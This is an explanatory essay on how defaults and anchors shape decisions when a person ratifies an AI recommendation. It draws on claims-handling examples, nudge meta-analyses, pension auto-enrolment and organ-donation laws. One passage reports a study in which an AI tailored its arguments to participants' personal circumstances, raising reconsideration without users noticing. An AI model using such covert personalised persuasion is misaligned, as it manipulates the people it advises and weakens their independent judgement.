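# Defaults and anchoring when a person keeps the final decision over an AI recommendation

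## Defaults, anchors and the difference between agreeing and being influenced

In many organisations, an AI system reads a file and proposes a decision, which an employee then accepts, changes or rejects. This arrangement is meant to keep a person in control of the outcome. Whether it does depends on how people respond to a proposal they have already seen, which psychologists and economists had studied for decades before current AI systems existed.

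A claims handler at an insurance company is reviewing a customer's claim for a flooded kitchen. An AI system has gone through the claim, the photographs and the policy, and her screen shows its recommendation to pay £4,200. She reads the summary for a minute and clicks "approve", though she had every right to refuse. Her click doesn't show whether she would have paid the same customer the same sum if the screen had shown something else. If she would have, the decision was hers and the AI saved her some work; otherwise, the AI made the decision and she signed off on it.

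### What is on the screen

The handler holds the *final decision*, which is the formal power to accept, change or reject the AI's proposal. She *ratifies* a proposal when she lets it stand and *overrides* it when she decides against it. Several things on her screen can affect how she uses that power, and ordinary speech doesn't distinguish between them.

The word "pay" is a *recommendation* because it explicitly states which option to take. "Probability of fraud: 4 per cent" would be a prediction, and she would have to decide whether 4 per cent is low enough to pay.

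A *default* is the outcome that takes effect if the person does nothing. When software recommends that a reviewer pay a claim, but the claim stays in her queue until she acts, payment is not the default. If the software pays at midnight unless she steps in, payment is the default, even if the screen doesn't recommend it. The recommendation and the default can also conflict, as when the AI advises refusal but the software will still pay at midnight unless she steps in. Researchers also use "default" more loosely, for an option that is preselected on a form the person still has to submit.

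The £4,200 is an *anchor*, a number or position that a person sees before judging and that draws their judgement toward it. An anchor can influence even someone who rejects it. A handler who thinks £4,200 is too high and pays £3,900 has overridden the AI, but she might have settled on £3,000 if she hadn't seen the AI's figure first.

*Framing the choice* means settling which options, evidence and measures the decider sees, and in what order. For example, a screen may offer "pay" and "refuse" but no button for sending a surveyor, or show only three of the customer's eleven photographs. This can affect the decision even without a recommendation. *Framing the Default* (Chandrashekar and Fillon, 2024) varied framing and defaults separately with 1,072 participants. A preselected job offer is a default, while asking people which of two offers to reject, instead of which to choose, is a frame. Framing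 can also change how strongly a recommendation influences people. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave everyone the same recommendation on the same evidence, but for some participants it fitted its arguments to their personal circumstances. Reconsideration was 59.2% with the personalised arguments and 35.0% without them. Participants who received the personalised arguments did not rate the AI as detectably more correct, intelligent or trustworthy, so asking users what they think of a system would have missed the change.

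### Why people stay with a default

The usual explanations are three, and Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, label them ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease refers to how little effort it takes to switch away from the default. A handler can agree with one click, but may have to open another page, pick a reason code and write two lines of justification to disagree. A preselected option also saves thought, since people may check only whether it is good enough, without comparing it with the others.

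Endorsement means that people read a default as advice from whoever set it. The handler may assume that her employer would not pay claims automatically without good reason. If this is right, a default should have less influence when people distrust whoever set it, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite experiments in which it did.

Endowment makes the default a reference point, so people compare the alternatives with what they already seem to have. Losses also feel larger than gains of the same size, so once the file shows the customer as paid, refusing feels like taking £4,200 away from him. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues describe, an arbitrary "status quo" label made a policy more attractive.

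These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. An easier override button reduces effort, but it doesn't address a handler's belief that the default is her employer's considered view. If the people who set the default know more than she does, following it is a reasonable way to use their knowledge.

### How strong the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues collected every study they could find, up to May 2017, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, which gave them 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake of the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), an effect that few other changes to how a choice is presented can match. When the choice was a plain yes or no, uptake was about 27 percentage points higher with the opt-out version.

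The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive, ten were statistically indistinguishable from zero and two were negative. About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling noise. *Meaningless Means #2*, a post by Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) on the research-methods blog Data Colada, describes a weak effect among economists travelling to a conference, of whom 39% paid a carbon-offset fee when they had to opt in and 44% when they had to opt out. The effect reversed among parents deciding whether their sons should have the human papillomavirus vaccine, with 75% accepting when the default was no vaccination and 52% when it was vaccination.

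Default effects were larger in consumer choices and smaller in environmental ones. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, suggests this is because defaults influence people most when they care least about the choice. Few people have strong feelings about their search engine, while many have firm views on climate policy. If so, an AI recommendation would influence a claims handler most on routine files, where she has no view of her own.

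Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two trained coders rate how likely each study's design was to bring ease, endorsement or endowment into play. Designs that scored high on endorsement or endowment produced bigger effects. Surprisingly, ease made no difference, but this is weak evidence against the common view that defaults work because people are lazy, since the ratings were rough and the studies seldom varied how hard it was to switch. Real policies do vary this. Chile, for example, went from a tick-box to a notarised statement for people who wished to opt out of organ donation. Even with all these factors in the model, over 90% of the variation reflected unexplained differences between studies.

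### The quarrel over publication bias

A default is a kind of *nudge*, a change in how someone presents a choice without removing any of the options. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 nudge effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. Two groups replied in the same journal, arguing that this was far too high because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over several statistical models of that bias and got a corrected estimate of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

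Neither reply rules out an effect of defaults. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information and for those that assist people, such as reminders. Their evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the choice, which include defaults. The estimated effect was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43. Szaszi and colleagues made an exception for defaults in their scepticism, but they cite the 58-study meta-analysis for it, so their opinion adds no independent support.

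Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to the averaging itself. The pool contained both a cafeteria study in which customers ate more pasta when they got bigger portions (d = 3.08) and a menu experiment that listed the vegetarian dishes separately (d = −0.24). Someone planning an intervention would learn nothing from the midpoint. They also suspect that bias could understate the effect of defaults, because researchers may not bother to test what everyone already knows. Jachimowicz and colleagues ran a check that fits this suspicion. It suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing and that adding them would raise the average to 0.80. They advise caution about such checks when studies differ as much as these do.

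The debate continued in September 2026, when Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticized the corrections for publication bias. The models behind them assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. With an average near zero, that implies nearly as many nudges backfire as succeed, although 91% of the observed estimates are positive. In the models, unpublished failures account for the gap. A lopsided spread, with many tiny effects and a few large ones, would fit the same data without a large number of unpublished failures. A re-analysis of the positive results alone gave an average of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. That average describes only the positive results and cannot account for nudges that backfired and went unpublished.

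Combining earlier meta-analyses has not settled how well nudges work. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) summarises a synthesis by Hu and colleagues of 14 meta-analyses. The average effect was 0.27, but it drops to about zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Structural nudges had a larger effect than informational ones (0.40 against 0.23), but the difference was not statistically reliable. Sceptics also cite trials by two government nudge units, which changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic studies (6.4 after Uri and colleagues found faulty entries). The main sample of government trials excluded default changes, so the 1.4 figure does not show how well defaults work.

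On balance, default effects look real and often large, and the evidence for them has held up better in this dispute than the evidence for nudges in general. The figure of 0.68 is a poor predictor of any particular default's effect, especially when a professional is reviewing an AI's output.

### Two seconds and ten cents

If defaults work on people who have no time to think, giving people more time should weaken the effect. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, tested this with small donations. Participants earned an extra ten cents and then chose whether to give it to charity (in some versions they only imagined the choice). The default was to donate for half of them and to keep the money for the other half. Some had two seconds to decide and others had as long as they liked.

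| | Donation is the default | Keeping the money is the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| No limit | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

These figures pool all the team's experiments, including pilots, with 2,359 participants. The team preregistered the largest experiment and ran it on a representative sample of 637 Americans. In that experiment, the figures without a time limit were 66% and 64%, which is not a reliable difference. Telling participants about the two-second limit weakened the default's effect, perhaps because the warning put them on guard.

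It is unclear how far this result generalises. Two seconds is barely enough to read a question and click, so some people may have ended up with the default only because the page moved on. White and colleagues asked participants whether they had felt able to respond, and the result held after adjusting for their answers, but self-report is a crude check. The "unlimited" groups were also quick, taking about six seconds on average in the two experiments that report it. The experiments therefore compare very short decisions with slightly longer ones, and do not show that a claims handler with ten minutes per file would resist a default she would follow if she had only one minute. Two earlier studies of slower decisions, about light bulbs and hotel amenities, found that time made no difference to the default's effect, and White and colleagues themselves list enrolment in a retirement plan as a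 slow decision in which the default held.

### Why agreement is the wrong thing to count

An insurer that wants to know whether its handlers are really deciding will probably start with the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. This rate is easy to compute from the logs, but it does not measure *influence*, which is how much the final decision changes when only the recommendation or default changes.

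Suppose the logs show that a reviewer agreed with the AI in 95 of 100 cases. That figure is compatible with very different amounts of influence. If she would have reached the AI's answer alone in 90 of the 100, there were 10 contested cases, in which the two would have differed, and the AI moved her in 5 of them. If she would have reached it alone in only 50, there were 50 contested cases and the AI moved her in 45.

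| Would have agreed alone | Contested cases | Cases the AI moved | Share of contested cases moved | Share of her 95 agreements due to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 47% |

Economists who study persuasion have a formal version of this. Jun and Lee's *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) studies the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who take an action after hearing a message, among those who would not otherwise take it (the fourth column). *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) adds the share of people who acted because of the message, among all those who took the action (the last column). It sorts people into the already persuaded, the never persuadable, the persuadable and the contrarian, who would take the action only if they did not hear the message.

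The arithmetic above assumes that there are no contrarians, meaning that seeing the AI's answer never pushed the reviewer away from it. Without that assumption, other combinations give the same total. In the first row, she might have abandoned 2 of the 90 answers she shared with the AI, out of irritation or distrust, and switched to its answer in 7 of the 10 contested cases, which also makes 95. At the extreme, she could have abandoned 5 and switched in all 10. The simple calculation therefore gives a minimum for how often she switched to the AI's answer, as *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) proves for the general case.

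All of this requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided alone, which the logs don't record. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same point about research that counts only final answers: without a decision from before the advice, nobody can separate reliance from what would have happened anyway. One way to find out is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds on such a prior judgement. When the answer is a number, the prior judgement can be used to calculate the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves. The drawback is that answering first changes the job, because most handlers see the AI's answer first, and a handler who has already written "refuse" has a position to defend.

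### Letting chance choose the recommendation

The better measure leaves the job as it is and varies the advice. Take cases with two possible answers, A and B, and let chance settle which one the AI favours. Then:

influence = P(person chooses A, when the AI favours A) − P(person chooses A, when the AI favours B)

Say an insurer shows handlers randomly assigned advice on 200 disputed claims. They pay 80 of the 100 claims where the advice is to pay and 30 of the 100 where it is to refuse, so influence is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Random assignment matters because an AI and a competent handler reading the same file will often agree for the same good reasons. When the advice is random, it is unrelated to the strength of the claim, so only the advice can account for a systematic difference in how often handlers pay.

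The formula holds whether or not the handler sometimes does the opposite of what the screen advises, but such cases affect what the result means. She would pay some claims whatever the screen showed, and these appear in both terms and cancel. The result is the share of cases in which she follows the advice minus the share in which she does the opposite. A value of 0.50 could mean that she follows the advice in half the cases and ignores it in the rest, or that she follows it in 60% and does the opposite in 10%.

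When a fair coin determines each recommendation, influence can also be calculated from the agreement rate. Someone who ignored the random advice would agree with it half the time, so influence is twice the agreement rate minus one. The handlers in the example agreed with the screen in 80 of the first hundred claims and 70 of the second, or 75% overall, which again gives an influence of 0.50. This calculation does not work for ordinary logs, because the recommendations in them are not random.

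Few organisations will give real customers randomly chosen advice, so most measurements of this kind come from experiments, including one with expert analysts in which a coin flip decided the advice. The measure also misses the effects of framing that both groups share. If both versions of the screen hide the same eight photographs and lack the same button, any effect on the handler occurs in both groups and cancels out in the subtraction.

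The influence score also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. An influence of 0.50 may come from a handler who follows the AI when it is right and resists when it is wrong, or from one who follows it without checking. Telling them apart requires knowing the correct answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the contested cases by who was right at first and whether the person changed their answer. When the person was right and the AI wrong, changing the answer is over-reliance and keeping it is correct self-reliance. When the person was wrong and the AI right, changing the answer is correct reliance on the AI and keeping it is a missed correction.

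*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which appropriate reliance requires telling a system's good advice from its bad. By this demanding standard, people who accept everything from an accurate system are merely complying, however good the results. If the AI is right more often than the handler and she cannot spot its errors, accepting every recommendation will give her customers the most correct decisions she can deliver, but her approval will change nothing.

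## Pension enrolment by default

Workplace pensions are useful for studying how long a default influences people, because payroll records cover the same employees for years. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a savings plan that employees fund with a percentage of each pay cheque. The employer often adds a *match*, such as 50 cents for every dollar the employee puts in. Employees decide how much to save and which funds to buy, and they can change both later.

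Under the older opt-in arrangement, new employees save nothing through the pension plan unless they sign up. With *automatic enrolment*, the employer signs up every new employee at a preset contribution rate, usually between 3% and 6% of pay, and invests the money in a preset fund. Employees can change the rate or the fund, or leave the plan, but deductions start unless they opt out. *Automatic escalation* then raises the rate every year, typically by one percentage point of pay, until it reaches a cap or the employee declines further increases. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most new 401(k) plans to include both features.

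### The first fifteen months

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees who joined a large American company after it switched to automatic enrolment with those who had joined earlier and had to sign up themselves. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a review by economists who did much of the early research, reports that among people with 3 to 15 months at the company, participation was 37% under the old system and 86% under the new one. Matching contributions had a much weaker effect. When another employer with automatic enrolment stopped matching, participation fell by only 8 percentage points.

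Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled workers had kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund. Comparing them with earlier recruits shows that the default influenced them, because few of those recruits had picked that rate and fund for themselves. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice.

People who join a company in different years may differ in other ways, but a randomised experiment also found a positive effect. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as matching 50% of employees' contributions did.

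The size of the preset contribution matters too. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that moved its default from 3% to 6% of pay, where 6% was the lowest rate that earned the full match. After 15 to 24 months, the recruits had settled as follows:

| | Contributing 3% | Contributing 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Default was 3% | 28% | 24% |
| Default was 6% | 4% | 49% |

The default still shifted about a quarter of employees on each rate more than a year after they joined. A low default can also reduce saving by keeping at 3% people who would otherwise have chosen more.

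### From 2.6 points to 0.6

Three of that review's four economists later worked with two new co-authors on *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), which estimates a much smaller effect of these policies on retirement savings. The team studied nine firms that introduced automatic policies between 2003 and 2011. Because the policies applied only to new recruits, the team could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

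Earlier studies had mostly looked at people who stayed with one employer. Choi and colleagues asked how much money remained in the retirement system when each person left the job. They assumed a constant investment return of 5% a year, then converted the final sum into the steady contribution rate that would have produced it. The averages describe people who spend their working lives moving between employers with identical plans and behave the same way at each one.

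A projection from the first year of employment, assuming that 85% of people accept escalation, gives an average gain of 2.6% of pay. After all the corrections, the gain is 0.6%. The table shows how the estimate falls for each type of policy, in percentage points of pay. Each row adds one correction to the row above.

| | Enrolment only (4 firms) | Escalation added to existing enrolment (2 firms) | Both introduced together (3 firms) |
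|---|---|---|---|
| First-year projection, 85% accept escalation | – | 1.82 | 3.50 |
| Actual acceptance of the first increase | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Five years of actual contributions | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Unvested matching money removed | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Withdrawals removed | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Part of the fall in the effect occurred because employees who had to sign up for themselves did so late, then raised their contributions faster than those whom the employer had enrolled. Beshears and colleagues report that in earlier research automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months, but by only 31 to 34 points after three years. At one of the nine firms, which had a 5% default, the gap in total contributions shrank from 2.3% of pay at the opt-out deadline to 0.6% by the end of the first year. Automatically enrolled employees were still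 more likely to be in the plan, so Choi and colleagues suspect that the default held some of them below the rate they would have chosen.

The records also show that many workers changed their rate repeatedly rather than choosing once and forgetting about it. At the four firms that introduced only enrolment, about half of the employees in each group who were still there after five years had changed their rate at least twice since their fourth month, and about a third had changed it at least three times.

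Refusals of escalation are the second reason, and they account for most of the fall at the two firms that added only escalation.

The third reason is *vesting*, the rule that employees own the employer's matching money only after they have worked at the firm for some time. At four of the nine firms, anyone who left within three years forfeited all of it. Between 43% and 90% of employees, depending on the firm, left within five years.

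Finally, people take money out when they leave a job. On average, 42% of the balance left the retirement system at that point. The share was over 90% for accounts of under $1,000, which an employer could close during the study period by sending the former employee a cheque without asking. For accounts of $20,000 or more, it was 16% or less. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so more of the savings it produces leave the retirement system this way.

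Only some of these four channels show people reconsidering a default. At the firms that introduced only enrolment, the estimate falls by 1.58 points between the first-year projection and the final figure. About 0.36 of that comes from using five years of contributions, which is mostly catch-up, and another 0.36 comes from vesting, which is a plan rule. The remaining 0.86, more than half, comes from withdrawals, some of which the employer caused. The headline drop from 2.6 to 0.6 therefore measures how much retirement money the default left behind, which is what a pension policymaker wants to know, but it is a poor measure of how far people escaped the default's influence.

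Nine firms is a small sample, and the recruits were young, with average ages between 30 and 38. Choi and colleagues cite larger samples with similar losses, including one of more than two million savers in which 40% of departing workers cashed out their whole balance. Munnell, in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, accepts the lower estimate but notes that a few thousand dollars can be welcome to someone between jobs. A withdrawal may therefore be sensible even if it lowers retirement savings.

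### Saying no to the next increase

Automatic escalation is the most useful part of this evidence for judging a final decision, because employees face the same default increase in contributions every year and can refuse it. Until recently, economists believed that about 85% of employees accepted the increases. Choi and colleagues tested this in 21 plans by checking whether contributions rose by one percentage point on the scheduled date.

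| | First date | Second date | Third date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees still at the firm | 43% | 36% | 29% |
| Only those below the plan's cap | 54% | 48% | 39% |
| Plans run by Vanguard | 63% | 63% | 60% |

The second row matters because employees already saving at or above the cap have no increase to accept. Even among employees who had one to accept, barely half accepted the first increase. The figures are averages across very different plans. Acceptance at the first date ranged from 14% to 87%, and a few plans were missing contribution records for more than half of their employees.

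The old figure of 85% came from a 2013 study by Shlomo Benartzi, Ehud Peleg and Richard Thaler. Most of their data ended before the first increase was due, so they could see who had opted out in advance but not whose contributions went up. Many people apparently did not opt out of the increase in advance but refused it when it was due. The study included one plan where the first increase had already happened, and only 9% had opted out, so the high figure seemed reliable at the time.

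Vanguard, a large investment company that administers retirement plans, reported the higher acceptance rates in the third row. Choi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the escalation date may have been more noticeable to employees in their own sample. If so, a default loses influence when something draws attention to the moment it takes effect. Software may also matter. At Vanguard, employees who change their contribution rate see a screen that asks whether they want escalation, with their previous answer preselected. Two other administrators, Voya and Empower, stop escalation for anyone who changes the rate.

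Choi and colleagues conclude that most of the people who accepted automatic increases would have raised their contributions at a similar pace without them. Contributions at the firms with escalation rose only a little faster than those of earlier recruits who had no automatic increases. When the team assumed that enough extra people accepted to match Vanguard's rates, and that none of them would otherwise have saved more, the gain from escalation alone rose from 0.23% to 0.87% of pay, still less than half of the original projection.

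People can keep accepting a default each time they encounter it when refusing would cost them money. In the United Kingdom, the minimum default pension contribution rose from 2% to 5% to 8% of income without a significant increase in opt-outs. But the employer's share, which people lose if they leave the scheme, also rose, from 1% to 3% of income.

### Doing nothing while having a view

In the early studies, workers would accept saving 3%, 6% or nothing, depending on the form. This seemed to suggest that most had no opinion about how much to save, but the economist Taha Choukhmane has a different explanation. His *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British survey. It found the familiar large effect of automatic enrolment after 12 months, but only a modest increase in savings after 36 months.

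He then modelled people who plan their spending and saving over a lifetime and face a *switching cost*, in time and bother, whenever they join a plan, leave it or change their rate. They act only when the benefit of acting now rather than waiting is larger than this cost. The model fits the observed behaviour with a switching cost of about $250, whereas previous studies had needed thousands of dollars.

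The estimate is so much lower because workers in Choukhmane's model who save nothing this year can save more in later years, so a year's delay costs them far less than the missing contributions. The early incentives are also weak. Suppose, leaving out taxes and other reasons to save, that a new employee earns $40,000 and would contribute 3%, or $1,200 a year, for which her employer would add a 50% match of $600. She keeps the match only if she stays long enough, and she puts the chance of that at one in three, so the match is worth about $200 to her. That is less than the $250 cost of signing up, so she doesn't sign up. Once she is sure of keeping the match, another year's delay would cost her $600, so she does. A colleague whom the employer enrolled on day one may stay in for the same reason, since avoiding saving a bit earlier than he would like isn't worth $250 to him.

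In this model, people who do nothing know roughly what they want and have judged that it can wait. This account fits well with their catching up later, and with another of Choukhmane's findings, which Choi and colleagues report, that people whom one employer enrolled automatically were less likely to save in their next job if they had to sign up there. They seem to treat the earlier savings as progress towards a goal. Choukhmane (2019), in an earlier version of *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, estimated the model on 34 American plans and found that it also predicted behaviour well in 86 others and in the British data.

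A good fit doesn't prove that workers reason this way, and procrastination would produce much of the same behaviour. Beshears and colleagues describe a 2001 survey at a large employer in which 68% of employees said they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Blumenstock and colleagues also attribute their Afghan result largely to a bias towards the present and the mental effort of comparing savings plans. The two accounts differ on whether waiting is a mistake, but in both, people can have a view and still leave a default alone. Some people may really have no view, such as the employees who took the default for advice.

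### When the matter comes back

A default can thus determine a person's first choice but have much less effect when the person reconsiders it. Pension savers have many occasions to reconsider because the deduction comes out of every pay cheque, the employer's match vests over time, and automatic escalation raises their contribution rate each year. They are also deciding about their own money and can easily correct a poor first choice.

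Few of these conditions hold for a claims handler who approves an AI's recommendations. She sees each claim once, so if she accepts a wrong refusal because checking it isn't worth the trouble, she has no later chance to correct it unless the customer appeals. She works with the same AI repeatedly and may learn when to distrust it, but only if someone tells her how earlier cases turned out.

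## Organ donation by default

Pension savers can correct a default themselves, even years later, but an organ donation default takes effect only after the person has died, when other people are involved. Under an *opt-in* law, people become donors only if they sign up. Under an *opt-out* law, the state presumes that every adult agrees to donate unless they have objected. British law calls this "deemed consent". Several governments have switched from opt-in to opt-out, hoping to get more organs for transplant.

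### The register

Much of the enthusiasm for switching to opt-out organ donation goes back to a short 2003 study by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein of Columbia University. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. In one group, new residents were not donors unless they opted in. In another, they were donors unless they opted out, and a third group had to choose without a default. In the opt-in group, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% of those who had to choose. The two defaults therefore led to donation rates 40 percentage points apart, although switching from the default took only a mouse click. Most of this gap came from the opt-in default, which kept many people from agreeing to donate when they would have done so if they had to choose.

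Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In four opt-in countries, an average of about 15% of people had signed up. The rates ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands, where the government had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register. In seven opt-out countries, about 98% of people counted as consenting, and the lowest rate was 86%, in Sweden.

The 98% for opt-out countries counts everyone who had not objected, including people who had never thought about it. Readers often misunderstand this. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, quotes the psychologist Dan Ariely describing the chart as the percentage of people "who are willing to donate their organs". Johnson and Goldstein also looked at actual donations between 1991 and 2001. After adjusting for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities,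 they estimated 16.4 donors per million people in opt-out countries and 14.1 in opt-in countries, a gap of 16%, compared with a more than sixfold gap on the register.

### Weak evidence of a wish

Signing up as a donor takes a little effort, so nearly everyone who does it wants to donate. People who don't opt out may want to donate, or may never have got round to objecting. Suppose 700 people in a town of 1,000 are willing to donate and 300 are not. Under an opt-in law, 280 of the 700 willing people sign up. Under an opt-out law, 30 of the 300 unwilling people object and the other 970 people do nothing.

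| | People | Share who are willing |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, signed up | 280 | 100% |
| Opt-in, did nothing | 720 | 58% |
| Opt-out, objected | 30 | 0% |
| Opt-out, did nothing | 970 | 72% |

If a daughter knows only that 70% of the town is willing to donate, learning that her father never opted out raises the chance that he was willing to only 72%. Under the opt-in law, he might have been one of the 280 people who left clear evidence of their wishes.

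Many opt-out countries let people record a "yes", but *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) describes a study of European Union countries in which people under opt-out laws were less likely to register a preference. *Underlying Wishes and Nudged Choices* (Lin, Osman and colleagues, 2018) found that people inferred a stronger wish to donate from signing up, or from a compulsory choice, than from not opting out. The ambiguity of not opting out contributed to families' decisions to refuse donation.

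### What relatives decide

In the United Kingdom, a specialist nurse usually talks to the family of a patient who could donate. All four nations now have "soft" opt-out laws, under which donation does not go ahead if the family refuses. The relatives therefore make the final decision, and the register provides a default that they can accept or override.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on the Potential Donor Audit* (2025) states that, in the year to March 2025, 86% of families agreed to donation when the patient had said or registered that they wanted to donate, compared with 48% when the law presumed consent. The following year, families refused in 602 of 1,092 cases of presumed consent (55%) and overruled 167 patients who had made their wish to donate known (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026).

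The gap between 86% and 48% probably overstates how much a recorded wish sways a family, because people who sign up may well come from families that already favour donation. The reasons relatives gave in 2024/25 also suggest that doubt about the patient's wishes explains only some of the refusals. Of 1,198 refusals, the audit attributes 144 to such doubt and 187 to the length of the donation process. In another 243, relatives reported that the patient had said they did not want to donate, but only 57 patients had registered an objection. Nobody can check these reports, but if most are true, relatives often correct the default with information missing from the register.

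Families have similar power in many other countries. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates* cites a 2012 comparison of 19 opt-out countries where people can also record a wish to donate. In 15 of them, doctors follow the family's objection even if the patient had recorded that wish. Steffel and colleagues report that doctors in Austria, by contrast, recover organs without consulting the family unless the patient had opted out.

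### Comparing countries and following them over time

Steffel and colleagues reviewed 14 studies that compared organ donation across countries and found that rates were about 30% higher on average under opt-out laws. They call the advantage consistent, though their summary lists three of the 14 studies as showing no reliable difference.

Opt-out and opt-in countries differ in much more than their donation laws. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) covers a sample of 26 countries. Most people were Catholic in 10 of the 16 opt-out countries but in only 2 of the 10 opt-in ones, and all five countries with English-style common law had opt-in rules. Researchers can adjust for religion and legal tradition, but both are so closely correlated with donation law that the data offer little basis for separating their effects from the law's.

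Comparing donation in one country before and after a change of law avoids this problem, but donation may have been rising anyway. Most of the before-and-after studies in Steffel and colleagues' review found increases, but few allowed for existing trends. The largest increase, 565% in kidney donations in Singapore, came from comparing 1988–1990 with 1970–1987, when transplant medicine was developing quickly. In Chile, donation fell by 29% in the two years after the law changed.

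Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, separated the change of law from the trend. They used yearly counts of deceased donors up to 2022 from Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, and fitted a model that can be written as:

log odds of donation = country's starting level + country's trend × years + effect of the switch + effect of the pandemic

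Each country's own trend shows what would have happened without the switch. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law. After the switch, they were 1.7% below what the trend predicted, with an interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. The data were about 160 times more likely under a model with no effect of the switch than under one that allowed for an effect. That ratio depends partly on how large an effect the alternative model allows for, although halving or doubling the range did not change the conclusion. The interval is easier to interpret, and it rules out an average gain anywhere near 30%. Donations also did not start to rise faster after the switch, as they would have if the new law needed time to work.

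Five countries is a small sample. Dallacker and colleagues started with 39 that had opt-out laws but dropped 27 for lack of data, mainly because reliable international records begin in the mid-1990s and most of these countries had changed their laws before then. They dropped four more because doctors there had already presumed consent before the law required it, so the new law didn't really change practice, and another three for both reasons. The result therefore describes fairly recent switches, and at least three of the five countries (Chile, Sweden and Wales) require the family's consent. It is weak evidence about Belgium, where several before-and-after studies found that kidney donations roughly doubled after a 1986 law. Spain, which has the world's highest donation rate, was also outside the sample. Its opt-out law dates from 1979, but donations began to rise only ten years later, after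 it had built a national network of transplant coordinators.

The model also has no comparison group of countries that kept their opt-in laws. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that did not. Deceased donation rose by an average of 1.2 donors per million people a year, but the interval ran from −0.7 to 3.1, which includes zero, so this study found no reliable average effect either. Results varied a lot by country, with gains of about five donors per million in Argentina and Wales and a loss of three in England.

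Wales is the most encouraging British case, but the evidence there is mixed too. The Welsh Government (2018) reported a consent rate of 80.5%, compared with 66.2% in England, which had not yet switched to an opt-out system. But Nation.Cymru's *Wales’ landmark opt-out organ donation law has had little impact* (2025) reported that researchers at Bangor University had not found the hoped-for rise in consent.

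Relatives' power to refuse may explain some of the variation between countries. Chan, Gupta and Xu (2026), in *Opt In?*, followed 94 countries and found that opt-out laws were associated with more donation only where the authorities enforced them strictly and families had little power to refuse. Weaker versions had a negligible or negative association with donation. In a laboratory experiment by the same team, opt-in rules produced at least as many donations as opt-out rules unless registering a wish was costly and the family could rarely overturn the result. Countries that adopt strict laws may also invest more in transplants, so the cross-country pattern alone cannot show that the laws increased donation, but the experiment supports that explanation.

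### Living donors

People can also donate a kidney while alive, and living donors account for about 39% of kidney transplants worldwide. Güntürkün and colleagues found that in the six countries that switched, living donation fell by 4.6 donors per million people a year (interval −8.6 to −0.6), or 29%, relative to the comparison countries. Living and deceased donors combined fell by 3.4 per million, a change that is not statistically reliable.

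Researchers have suggested that people think an opt-out law has solved the organ shortage. In a survey of 435 people, Austrians, who have an opt-out law, were less willing than Germans, who have an opt-in one, to give an organ to a friend, a distant relative, an acquaintance or a stranger. The Austrians had been told in the survey that 99.5% of their compatriots were registered donors. Such figures count everyone who hasn't objected, so this one could easily have made people think there were plenty of organs.

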